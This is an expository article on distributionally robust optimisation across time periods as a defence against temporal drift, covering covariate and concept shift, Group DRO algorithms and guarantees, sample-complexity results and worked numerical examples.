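# Distributionally robust optimisation across time periods as protection against temporal drift

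## Temporal drift and the idea of training for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a method for making decisions or training statistical models when the probability distribution of future data is uncertain. Ordinary training minimises a model's average error on the available data. DRO minimises its average error under the worst distribution in a set that the modeller considers plausible. The idea goes back to the 1950s and applies to many sources of uncertainty, including change over time. For example, a hospital may train a model on past years' records and use it on next year's patients, who may be a different mix of people or fall ill for different reasons. DRO across time periods uses the differences between past years as a guide to how different the next one might be, and trains the model to perform as well as possible in a bad year.

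Temporal drift is change over time in the distribution that produces the data. For example, Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, trained neural networks to tell male from female students in yearbook portraits of American high-school seniors. The portraits came from a collection of 37,921 taken between 1905 and 2013. The most accurate networks classified about 93% of portraits correctly when the test portraits came from the latest years in the training data, and about 79% when they came from later years, by which time hairstyles, clothing and image quality had changed.

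Ordinary testing hides temporal drift because the test data is a random sample from the same years as the training data, so a model can pass the test and fail the year after. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, describe a model that estimated flu cases from internet searches. It did remarkably well in 2008, but by 2013 it was predicting double the true incidence.

We can divide time into periods, such as years, three-year blocks or windows of months, and treat the data from each period as coming from a single distribution. The past periods have distributions $P_1, \dots, P_T$. People will use the model on data from the unseen next-period distribution, $P_{T+1}$.

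### Two kinds of change

Each distribution over inputs $x$ and outcomes $y$ factors as $P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$. Covariate shift is a change in $P(x)$, the distribution of inputs, and concept shift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, the way outcomes depend on inputs. *Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning based hashing schemes* (2025) gives the example of a news site that predicts which articles a reader will like. Covariate shift occurs if the news changes while the reader's interests stay the same, and concept shift occurs if the interests change while the news stays the same. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) notes that much of the literature calls covariate shift "virtual" concept drift and concept shift "real" concept drift.

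Real cases tend to mix these kinds of drift. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes hospital records in which a new system of diagnostic codes changed the inputs, and the COVID-19 pandemic changed which patients were at risk of suicide. A change in coding rules can cause both kinds of drift at once, since the codes often define the outcome as well as the inputs.

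How well training can protect against drift depends on the type of shift. Under covariate shift alone, a model that has learned the correct relation between inputs and outputs for every input remains correct. Errors arise only where the old data were too sparse for the model to learn that relation. Under concept shift, the correct answer for the same input changes between periods, so no single model that ignores the date can be right in all of them. Training on several periods can at best find a compromise.

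How common each kind is depends on the data. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), changes in the inputs prevail in image tasks, where people keep labelling the same picture the same way, while changes in $P(y \mid x)$ prevail in tabular data, where important variables are missing. When $P(y \mid x)$ changes, the old data "may provide little insight" about the new. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) also reports that the assumption of pure covariate shift often fails on real datasets. A method that handles only changes in the inputs would therefore miss much of the problem.

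### From the average to the worst case

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM), one of the principles of learning that Vapnik (1991), in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, set out. Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters and $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ for its loss, a number that measures how bad its prediction is on one example. With $n$ training examples, ERM picks

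$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

Now suppose the examples come from $T$ periods, with $n_t$ of them in period $t$, and let $\hat L_t(\theta)$ be the model's average loss in period $t$. Sorting the sum by period gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{n_t}{n}\,\hat L_t(\theta).$$

Pooling several years amounts to training on one fixed distribution, a mixture of the yearly ones, which Yao and colleagues write as $\sum_t \lambda_t P_t$. The weights $\lambda_t$ depend only on the number of records in each year, so a year with twice the records counts twice as much, however old it is. ERM ignores the order of the years, so it would return the same model if the dates were shuffled.

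Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann (2025) point out in *Don't Look Back in Anger* that when the distribution changes, a long data history makes estimates more precise but ties them to conditions that no longer hold. A short history is more relevant but noisier.

DRO replaces the fixed mixture with a set. The modeller chooses an ambiguity set $\mathcal{Q}$, the set of distributions over which to take the worst case, and solves

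$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big].$$

The inner maximisation in the formula scores each model by its highest expected loss over the distributions in $\mathcal{Q}$, and the outer minimisation chooses the model with the lowest score. If the next-period distribution lies in $\mathcal{Q}$, the chosen model's expected loss in that period cannot exceed its score. This bound does not apply to distributions outside $\mathcal{Q}$.

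The idea of preparing for the worst case is older than machine learning. Between 1939 and 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald developed what is now called the maximin rule, which is to choose the decision whose worst outcome is least bad. (With losses in place of payoffs, the rule minimises a maximum, hence "minimax".) Suppose that going without an umbrella is worth 5 to a walker in sunshine and −9 in rain, while carrying one is worth 1 and −5. Under this rule, the walker should carry the umbrella, because −5 is better than −9. In 1958 Herbert Scarf extended the worst case to probability distributions, using the example of a seller who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Robust optimisation, which A. L. Soyster proposed in 1973, seeks a decision that works for every value of the unknown quantities in a given set. It received little attention until the late 1990s.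 Critics found it too cautious for practical use because it treats all those values alike, however unlikely some of them are. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), this criticism pushed researchers towards worst cases over distributions. The name DRO caught on after a 2010 paper by Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye.

The solution depends on the size and shape of the ambiguity set. *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2022) describes two extremes. The problem becomes ordinary minimisation of expected loss when the set contains only the true distribution, and robust optimisation when it contains every distribution on the possible values. A modeller wants a set large enough to contain the future distribution but small enough to exclude implausible ones. A set that is too large makes the solution conservative,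 meaning that it gives up performance on likely futures to limit the loss on unlikely ones. For example, if the chance of rain is only one in ten, a walker who carries the umbrella gets 0.4 on average, compared with 3.6 for going without it.

### Where time enters the ambiguity set

Data with dates on them allow three constructions.

One choice of ambiguity set is the past periods and all mixtures of them, $\mathcal{Q} = \{\sum_t q_t P_t\}$, with weights $q_t$ that are non-negative and sum to one. The expected loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the losses on its periods, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and the worst case over the set is the worst past period. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used the same construction for known groups, such as photographs of waterbirds against land backgrounds, because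 they feared that broader sets would yield models tuned to implausible distributions. Yao and colleagues replaced the groups with windows of time, and the resulting method is called Group DRO over periods. Statisticians had a related interest in what holds across all the data. *Confidence Intervals for Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data* (2015) deals with regressions whose best coefficients differ between groups or change slowly over time.

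A mixture of past periods contains only values that occurred in at least one of them. If a shop sold 10 units every day one year and 20 every day the next, a mixture of the two years has some days at 10 and some at 20, but none at 30. A future that repeats an earlier period falls inside the set of mixtures. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* gives changing seasons as a case of such recurring drift. A steady trend, however, soon moves the data outside the set.

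The modeller can instead consider every distribution within some distance of the past data, a set called a ball, and choose the radius so that the next period should fall inside. The choice of distance determines what the ball contains. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) uses distances under which the alternatives can only reweight values that the original distribution already produces. Hard examples may become more frequent, but if the shop has never sold 30, no distribution in the ball includes sales of 30. The Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability mass must be moved to turn one distribution into another, also allows values that never occurred. Keehan and colleagues use it to build a ball around past observations, giving more weight to recent ones, and assume a limit on how far the distribution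 can have moved since each observation. The ball does not favour either direction, however, so one wide enough to include a rise in sales to 30 will usually include a fall as well.

One approach combines data from past periods with an estimate of the next period's distribution, because the worst part of the past may have little to do with what comes next. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Temporally and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Cold-Start Recommendation*, illustrate this with three groups of items on a recommendation site. Worst-case training concentrates on the small group that the model serves worst, while a different group is growing and will dominate the new items. Their method accounts for such trends as well as the worst case.

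Xiong and colleagues use recent data for the same purpose in a method they call ADAPT. They fit a separate model to each past year and one to the current year, then treat weighted averages of these models' coefficients as candidates for how outcomes may depend on inputs in future. To exclude obsolete patterns, ADAPT discards candidates that predict poorly on a held-out part of the current data, and a tuning parameter sets how strict this filter is. ADAPT then minimises the worst-case loss over the remaining candidates.

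Nobody has data from next year, so any such estimate of the target has to come from other sources. The modeller can use the most recent samples as a stand-in, extend a trend, or write down a scenario, such as a new coding system or a doubling of demand. Each option rests on an assumption about how the world changes, which cannot be checked against data in advance. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, write that without strong assumptions or access to the future, "the future can be arbitrarily different." They averaged the parameters of past models and also extrapolated them forwards, on tasks from news summaries to satellite images, and found no method that consistently beat using the latest model. This finding weakens confidence in the target estimates that some worst-case training relies on, though it is not direct evidence against worst-case training, because the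 methods tested were not DRO methods.

### What the protection has to show

The value of worst-case training against drift depends on whether it protects against shifts that were not in the data and how much it reduces performance when little changes.

The worst-case guarantee covers only distributions in the ambiguity set, and a set built from past data is limited by what those data contain. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge this limit for ADAPT, which assumes that future shifts broadly follow earlier patterns. They write that a new pandemic would call for additional strategies. A model may still do well outside its set, for instance if worst-case training led it to rely on features that are stable in every period, but this has to be tested by experiment.

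Duchi and Namkoong note that DRO is not guaranteed to do better than ERM when the actual shift is not the worst one. The hospital study by Xiong and colleagues suggests how much worse it might do. They predicted suicide attempts from the records of mental-health patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, and scored models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who made an attempt above a random one who did not (0.5 is guessing). With training and test data from the same year, and so no later drift, a pooled model averaged 0.800 and ADAPT 0.815. A maximin model, which takes the worst case over the separate years without ADAPT's filter, averaged 0.730.

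When the researchers tested on 2020 and trained on progressively older data, the maximin model's performance hardly changed and declined most slowly in the long run. It was also the least accurate on average, at 0.808 compared with 0.846 for pooling and 0.881 for ADAPT. These figures may not carry over to Group DRO over periods, because this maximin method scores each year by the improvement over a model with no predictors, which tends to shrink its coefficients.

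## How worst-case training over past periods works and what it guarantees

Group DRO over periods looks for the model that does best in its own worst past period. Let $L_t(\theta)$ be the expected loss of model $\theta$ in period $t$, and let $q_1, \dots, q_T$ be non-negative weights that sum to one. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} q_t\, L_t(\theta).$$

The inner maximisation is over all mixtures of periods. A mixture's loss is a weighted average of the losses on its periods, so it can't exceed the loss on the worst single period. The objective is therefore equivalent to $\min_\theta \max_t L_t(\theta)$, and searching over mixtures is unnecessary.

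The trained model need not suit only one period, because lowering the loss in the worst period often raises it in another, until that other period becomes the worst. The solution is then a model for which two or more periods tie for the highest loss. The shop in the earlier example sold 10 units every day one year and 20 every day the next. Suppose it must forecast daily sales with a single number, the loss is the absolute error, and it has records for 300 days of the first year and 200 of the second. ERM forecasts 10, because most recorded days had sales of 10, and is wrong by 10 units throughout the second year. Group DRO forecasts 15 and is wrong by 5 in both years. The average error over the records is 4 with ERM and 5 with group DRO.

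Ordinary training with fixed weights for the periods would take less computation than DRO, but it does not always give the same model. Sagawa and colleagues proved that suitable weights exist when the loss is convex in the parameters (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys). In the shop, these weights are one half for each year, but they do not single out the DRO forecast, because every forecast between 10 and 20 has the same weighted loss of 5. Suitable weights may not exist when the loss is non-convex, as it is for neural networks. In a counterexample with two data points from the same researchers, the DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of weights leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0. Even where good weights exist, finding them amounts to solving the DRO problem, so the algorithm adjusts the weights and the model together.

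### One update of the algorithm

The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps one weight per period and usually starts with equal weights. At each step it multiplies every weight by the exponential of that period's loss times a step size $\eta$, and divides by the total so that the weights again sum to one:

$$q_t \leftarrow \frac{q_t\, e^{\eta \hat L_t(\theta)}}{\sum_{s} q_s\, e^{\eta \hat L_s(\theta)}}.$$

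Then it updates the parameters $\theta$ with a small gradient descent step on the weighted loss $\sum_t q_t \hat L_t(\theta)$, where $\hat L_t$ is the average loss on the records of period $t$.

Suppose there are three periods with losses 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the weights start at one third each, and $\eta = 1$. The exponentials are 1.221, 1.350 and 2.460, which add up to 5.031, so the new weights are about 0.24, 0.27 and 0.49. The worst period now has almost half the weight in the gradient step. If the losses stayed the same, a second update would give 0.16, 0.19 and 0.65. Practitioners often choose a much smaller step size. At $\eta = 0.01$ the first update gives 0.332, 0.333 and 0.335, and a period's loss has to stay higher than the others for many steps before that period dominates.

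Because the updates multiply, a period's weight reflects the sum of its losses so far. Only differences between periods matter, so adding 1 to all three losses leaves the weights unchanged. A period with very noisy outcomes will thus keep gaining weight even if no model could do better there. For this reason, some methods use excess loss instead, such as the one in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026).

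Computing every period's loss at every step would be slow on large datasets. Training can instead draw a single example or a small batch, update the weight of the period it came from, and scale the gradient by that weight. Sagawa and colleagues found that this took less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data. They preferred to adjust the weights gradually because they had found an earlier algorithm, which switched to the worst group at each step, unstable in some settings.

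For convex losses there is a proof that the procedure converges. It treats training as a repeated game in which one player sets the weights to raise the loss and the other sets the parameters to lower it. The players need not settle down. When the shop's forecast is above 15, the first year has the larger error and gains weight, which eventually pulls the forecast below 15, and then the second year gains weight. The forecast can circle 15 indefinitely while its average over time approaches 15. Accordingly, the theorem is about the average of the parameters over all $S$ steps. Its worst-period loss exceeds the lowest achievable one by an expected amount of at most

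$$2T\sqrt{\frac{10\,\big(B_\Theta^2 B_\nabla^2 + B_\ell^2 \log T\big)}{S}},$$

where the three constants bound the size of the parameters, the gradients and the loss. Halving the error takes four times as many steps. The theorem does not cover neural networks. For those, Sagawa and colleagues offer only the observation that the algorithm behaved well in their experiments.

### What the guarantee covers

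Suppose that the next period is a mixture of past ones, $P_{T+1} = \sum_t \lambda_t P_t$. Expected loss is an average, so it splits the same way:

$$L_{T+1}(\theta) = \sum_{t} \lambda_t\, L_t(\theta)\ \le\ \max_{t}\, L_t(\theta).$$

The loss in the next period is at most the worst past loss. This bound holds for every model, including one trained by ERM, and doesn't require knowing the $\lambda_t$ in advance. Group DRO makes the bound as small as possible, which is 5 units for the shop's forecast, compared with 10 for the ERM forecast. A smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller loss in every future period. If sales go back to 10, the ERM forecast is exactly right and the Group DRO forecast is off by 5.

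When the next period is not a mixture of past ones, the bound weakens by an amount that depends on how far outside it lies. Let $Q$ be any mixture of past periods. One measure of the distance between $Q$ and $P_{T+1}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. It equals the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the loss always lies between 0 and $M$, moving that share can raise the expected loss by at most $M$ times its size. Choosing the closest mixture gives

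$$L_{T+1}(\theta)\ \le\ \max_{t}\, L_t(\theta)\ +\ M \cdot \min_{Q}\, \mathrm{TV}(P_{T+1}, Q).$$

For example, suppose a hospital's model misclassifies at most 20% of patients in any past year. Next year, 95% of patients resemble some mixture of patients from past years, and 5% have a new disease. The total variation distance between next year's distribution and that mixture is at most 0.05, so the model's error rate next year is at most 20% + 5% = 25%.

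Total variation is a blunt measure, since it ignores how far the probability moves. If the shop starts selling 21 units a day, or 30, the distance from every mixture of its past is 1 in both cases, and the bound is useless. The Wasserstein distance $W$ does better here, provided that the loss changes by at most $K$ for each unit of distance between two examples. ($K$ is called the Lipschitz constant.) Moving probability over an average distance $W$ then raises the expected loss by at most $K \cdot W$:

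$$L_{T+1}(\theta)\ \le\ \max_{t}\, L_t(\theta)\ +\ K \cdot \min_{Q}\, W(P_{T+1}, Q).$$

For absolute error, $K$ is 1. If sales jump to 30, the closest mixture is the year with sales of 20, which is 10 units away, so the robust forecast of 15 has an error of at most $5 + 10 = 15$. Its actual error is also 15, so no smaller bound of this form would hold in general.

The Wasserstein bound requires a loss with a Lipschitz constant, such as the smoother losses used in training. It does not apply to the error rate, because a tiny change in an input near the decision boundary can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Under concept shift, the distance must also count changes in the outcome, and the modeller has to choose how heavily to weight them. The distance to the next period is also unknown in advance. The modeller can measure how far each past period lay from mixtures of earlier periods, but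 has to assume that the next one will be no farther.

### From true losses to training losses

The bounds above apply to the expected losses $L_t$, but the algorithm uses only the averages $\hat L_t$ over the available records. When a period has few records, a model can fit them well and still predict poorly on new data from that period. In one network that Sagawa and colleagues trained, accuracy on new data was 15.4 percentage points below training accuracy for the smallest group and 1.0 point below for the largest.

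Their remedy is to add $C/\sqrt{n_t}$ to each group's training loss before taking the maximum, where $n_t$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a constant that the modeller tunes. This raises the loss most for small groups, so they are more likely to be the maximum. On the waterbird photographs, it raised accuracy on the worst group from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On a set of celebrity faces, accuracy on the worst group rose by only 1.1 points. For data over time, the correction would matter most if some periods have few examples because record-keeping began slowly or the latest period is incomplete.

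Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, allow for error in each group's distribution more directly. They put a Wasserstein ball around each group's data and take the worst case over all the distributions in the balls and their mixtures. They give temporal drift within a group as one reason. If each group were a past year, these distributions would include moderate departures from every year as well as returns to any of them.

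Their algorithm adds a search by gradient ascent. For each training example, it looks for an altered example with a higher loss, subtracting a penalty of $\gamma$ for each unit of distance from the original. It then updates the group weights using these altered losses and takes a gradient step on the parameters. If the search found the true maximum, the expected loss under any distribution at distance $W$ from a group's data would be at most that group's penalised loss plus $\gamma W$. This bound has the same form as the Lipschitz bound, but it replaces the Lipschitz constant, which is hard to know for a neural network, with $\gamma$, which the modeller chooses.

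They tested the method on census records, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000, with six groups formed from race and income. To create a shift, they trained on equal shares of each education level and tested on the natural shares. Accuracy on the worst group was 0.61, compared with 0.56 for Group DRO and 0.08 for ERM. The gap between the two robust methods is small, because their results varied by about 0.06 and 0.04 over ten runs. The gap was wider when they varied the share of highly educated people in the test data from 10% to 90%. Their method stayed between 0.60 and 0.63, while Group DRO scored around 0.40 to 0.45. These shifts were artificial and changed only one variable, so it is still unclear how much the extra balls help against real drift.

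### When worst-case training changes nothing

If one model has the lowest possible loss in every period, it minimises both the maximum loss and the average loss under any weights. Group DRO can therefore improve on ERM only when there is a trade-off between periods, so that lowering the loss in one raises it in another. Concept shift usually creates such a trade-off, but pure covariate shift does so only if the model is too simple, or the data too sparse, for the model to be accurate on all inputs.

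A large neural network can remove the competition from the training data by memorising them. If it fits every record perfectly, all periods have zero training loss and the worst-case objective has nothing left to improve. In 2019 Sagawa and colleagues showed how much this matters, using image and language networks that were standard at the time (ResNet50 and BERT). Each of their three tasks had a misleading shortcut and a small group for which it failed:

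- Waterbirds or land birds: 4,795 training photographs, of which 56 showed waterbirds on land.
- Blond or dark hair in celebrity faces (CelebA): 162,770 photographs, including 1,387 blond men.
- Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (MultiNLI): 206,175 pairs. Words such as "never" usually signalled contradiction, but 1,521 pairs contained one although the second sentence did follow.

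Each network was trained by ERM and by Group DRO under three setups: the usual settings, a much stronger penalty on large parameters, and the usual penalty with only a few passes through the data. The table gives accuracy on the worst group in new data.

| Training | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | ERM | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| | Group DRO | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
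| Strong penalty | ERM | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
| | Group DRO | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Early stopping | ERM | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| | Group DRO | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

With the usual settings, both methods fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group, and Group DRO helped only on the bird photographs. When regularisation kept the networks from fitting every example, ERM did poorly on the small group. Group DRO did better on that group, but its average accuracy was up to about three points lower.

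Part of the contrast in the table arises because regularisation made ERM worse. In a fairer comparison, with each method tuned separately, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 63.7% and 47.8% on the two image tasks and 66.4% on the sentence task, while Group DRO's was 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7%. Sampling every group equally often, with no worst-case search, achieved most of the gain on the image tasks (88.0% and 83.3%) but reached only 64.8% on the sentences. Equal weights for all periods are therefore worth trying alongside Group DRO over periods, and they need no computation.

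Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, later explained why the weights stop mattering. In a linear model with more parameters than examples, every gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. The weights affect the combination added at each step, but if the inputs are linearly independent, only one total combination fits all the examples exactly. Any method that reaches zero loss from the same starting point must therefore arrive at the same model. In their demonstration on six images of handwritten digits (five zeros and a one), ERM, fixed weights and Group DRO all converged to the same parameters. They extended the proof to very wide neural networks, provided that the weights settle at positive values. They also showed that regularisation helps only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen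 the fit to the training data.

The difficulty persists with newer models. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to label sentences in messages between patients and clinicians, using 1,268 training sentences and nine kinds of communication as the groups. On the three smaller models, ordinary Group DRO did worse than plain fine-tuning, by an average of 1.9 points on the main labels and 1.6 on finer ones (measured by F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both false alarms and misses). They attribute this partly to noise, since a small batch contains few examples of each group and the group losses therefore fluctuate. Their own variant, which smooths each group's loss over time and raises the weight of hard groups without lowering that of easy ones, improved on plain fine-tuning for all four models. Within that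 variant, stronger regularisation lowered the validation loss of all nine groups, which agrees with the older finding.

### DRO objectives that return the ordinary classifier

Worst-case and average training can also coincide without memorisation. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, studied balls in which the alternative distributions can reweight each individual example, as in the work of Duchi and Namkoong. They proved that for a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the classifier with the lowest worst-case error is the one with the lowest ordinary error.

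This is because every mistake counts the same. The worst reweighting moves as much weight as the ball allows from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones, so the worst-case error depends only on the share of examples the classifier gets wrong. With one standard measure of distance (the Pearson divergence) and a radius of 0.5, a classifier that is wrong on 10% of examples has a worst-case error of 31%, and one that is wrong on 20% has a worst-case error of 48%. A classifier with a lower ordinary error always has a lower worst-case error too, except that very poor classifiers can tie at 100%.

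Practitioners train classifiers with smoother losses, but this does not fix the method. Hu and colleagues showed that if the model class is unrestricted and data are unlimited, the robust objective still leads to the best classifier for the training distribution. With a limited binary classifier, a solution of the robust problem also solves ERM with a steeper loss, which puts more emphasis on large errors. This makes the model more sensitive to outliers but not usefully robust to drift.

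Weighting whole groups avoids the problem because the result then depends on which groups the errors fall in. For example, with two periods of equal size, one classifier might be wrong 10% of the time in both, and another 2% of the time in one and 16% in the other. The first has a higher average error (10% against 9%) but does better in its worst period. Hu and colleagues recommend using such groups and suggest forming them by time and place, since data collected in the same situation are likely to "share the same destiny" when the distribution shifts.

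They compared the methods on eight datasets, using linear models with the outcome classes as groups and allowing a limited reweighting of the groups. The benefit varied a great deal, so a modeller can't assume that giving up average accuracy will improve the worst case. On records of blood donors, group weighting cut the worst-case error from 62.3% to 36.7% but raised the ordinary error from 22.4% to 33.4%. On a set of phishing websites, it improved the worst case slightly without raising the ordinary error. On satellite images, it raised the ordinary error by seven points and left the worst-case error unchanged at about 39.5%.

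### How much data and computing it takes

Theorists study how many examples Group DRO needs to bring the worst-group loss within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable. Their results assume convex losses and omit constant factors. The convergence bound of Sagawa and colleagues implies about $T^2 \log T / \varepsilon^2$ examples for $T$ groups. In *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022) proved that any algorithm needs at least about $T/\varepsilon^2$. In *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) gave algorithms that need about $T \log T/\varepsilon^2$, which for ten yearly periods is a tenth of the number implied by the bound of Sagawa and colleagues.

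Adding periods increases the number of samples needed by less than these formulas suggest, because the formulas treat the model's complexity as a constant. *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán, 2024) summarises results for classification into two classes in which the number needed is about $(d + T)/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ measures the complexity of the model class. A linear classifier with 99 inputs has $d = 100$. Since $d$ is counted once rather than once per period, going from one period to ten raises $d + T$ only from 101 to 110.

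Nguyen and colleagues also show that fewer examples suffice when, for every model, a few groups have clearly higher losses than the rest. The number of such groups then replaces $T$ in the main term, though the algorithm needs extra examples at the start to identify them. A history with one or two exceptional years might meet this condition. Under slow drift, neighbouring years have similar losses, so there may be no clear gap.

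All these counts assume that the learner can draw fresh examples from whichever group it likes. That is possible when a hospital is still labelling its old records, but the past itself produces no new data. For groups with fixed, unequal numbers of examples, Zhang and colleagues analysed a weighted version of the objective. Apart from logarithms, their best bound on the error for period $t$ shrinks like

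$$\frac{1}{n_{\min}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_t}},$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest period. With 1,000 records in the smallest period, a larger one benefits from its additional records up to about a million, after which the first term dominates. A very short period can thus hold back the guarantee for all the others, which is a reason to merge it with a neighbour.

On a fixed dataset, the computation is manageable in theory as well as in practice. The method in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Ball Oracle Acceleration* (Carmon and Hausler, 2022) needs about $N\varepsilon^{-2/3} + \varepsilon^{-2}$ evaluations of individual losses and gradients for $N$ training examples, again ignoring constants and logarithms. With 100,000 examples and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is roughly 22 passes through the data.

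Batch size also affects running time. Earlier algorithms with near-optimal guarantees used either one example per update or one from every group. Bai, Yu and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries*. Their method accepts any number of examples from 1 to $T$ and lets it change from step to step, for instance because human reviewers can label only so many cases a day. Larger batches save time because they mean fewer updates, while the total number of examples stays at about $T \log T/\varepsilon^2$. When training linear classifiers on a synthetic dataset with 20 groups and on diabetes records with 12, they reached the same worst-group loss about 5 to 13 times faster than with one example per update.

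More computing does not help when a period is bad for reasons that will not recur. Soma and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both warn that a single outlier group can dominate the maximum, as a pandemic year could for a hospital's model. One remedy is to minimise the average of the $k$ highest losses instead of the highest alone. With losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and $k = 2$, the objective is 0.6 rather than 0.9, and the period with loss 0.3 now influences the model. This is equivalent to capping each period's weight at $1/k$, which weakens the guarantee. With $k = 2$, it covers futures in which at most half the data resemble the outlier year, but no longer covers a future that repeats that year in full.

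## A worked example: gains and losses under four kinds of drift

An outlier year can make worst-case training too cautious, depending on how likely such a year is to return. We can work this out exactly in a one-parameter model, which also covers steady drift, noisy periods and no drift.

Suppose that the outcomes in period $t$ have mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$, and that the model predicts every outcome with the same number $c$. Under squared loss, the expected loss in that period is

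$$L_t(c) = (c - \mu_t)^2 + \sigma_t^2.$$

The variance is noise that no constant can remove. The first term is the excess loss, the model's loss minus the lowest loss any model in the class could reach in that period. Since the model has no inputs, a change in the mean is pure concept shift.

If every period has the same number of records, the ERM solution is the average of the period means. When the variances are equal, the worst period is the one whose mean lies farthest from $c$, so the Group DRO solution is the midpoint between the lowest and highest means, regardless of the means in between.

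Duchi and Namkoong analyse the same model for outcomes in several dimensions, where the robust solution is the centre of the smallest ball that contains all the means. They also show how to approach this point without knowing which group each record came from, by minimising the average loss over the worst-predicted share $\alpha$ of the data. With $\alpha = 1$ this is ERM, and as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, the solution moves from the average to the centre of the ball.

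### Steady drift

Suppose four past periods have means 0, 1, 2 and 3 and equal variances, and the next period has mean 4. The average and the midpoint of the past means are both 1.5, so ERM and Group DRO make the same forecast, with an excess loss of $(4 - 1.5)^2 = 6.25$. Fitting the last period alone gives a forecast of 3 and an excess loss of 1.

Worst-case training adds no protection here because every mixture of the past periods has a mean between 0 and 3, and the next period's mean is outside that range. The forecast of 1.5 keeps the excess loss at or below 2.25 for all of those mixtures, but not for the next period. A longer history increases the excess loss of both methods. With ten periods whose means run from 0 to 9, and a next mean of 10, both methods forecast 4.5 and have an excess loss of 30.25, while training on the last period alone still gives an excess loss of 1.

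The tie between ERM and Group DRO depends on even steps and equal numbers of records. If the four periods have 100, 200, 300 and 400 records, as they might when record-keeping expands, the pooled average rises to 2 and ERM's excess loss falls to 4. Group DRO does not depend on the counts, so its estimate stays at 1.5. If instead the counts are equal but the drift speeds up, with means of 0, 1, 3 and 6 followed by 10, Group DRO has a slightly lower excess loss than ERM (49 against 56.25). Fitting only the last period still gives a lower excess loss than either, at 16.

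Fitting the last period is risky if the drift reverses. If the mean in the first example returns to 0, the forecast of 3 has an excess loss of 9, compared with 2.25 for the forecast of 1.5. Recency weighting, which gives newer data more weight, is a compromise between the two.

### One abnormal period

Now let the means be 0, 0, 0 and 4, again with equal variances. The fourth period might be a pandemic year. ERM forecasts 1 and Group DRO forecasts 2. Their excess losses depend on what comes next:

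| Next mean | ERM (forecast 1) | Group DRO (forecast 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (back to normal) | 1 | 4 |
| 4 (abnormal again) | 9 | 4 |
| 6 (further in the same direction) | 25 | 16 |
| −2 (the opposite direction) | 9 | 16 |

The first two rows show the tradeoff in being conservative. Group DRO does worse by 3 in a normal period and better by 5 in an abnormal one.

If the abnormal state recurs with probability $p$ and the mean is otherwise 0, ERM's expected excess loss is $(1-p) + 9p = 1 + 8p$, and Group DRO's is 4 either way. Group DRO therefore has the lower expected loss only if $p$ is above 3/8. For any such choice between two models, the break-even probability is

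$$p^* = \frac{\text{premium}}{\text{premium} + \text{saving}} = \frac{3}{3 + 5} = \frac{3}{8}.$$

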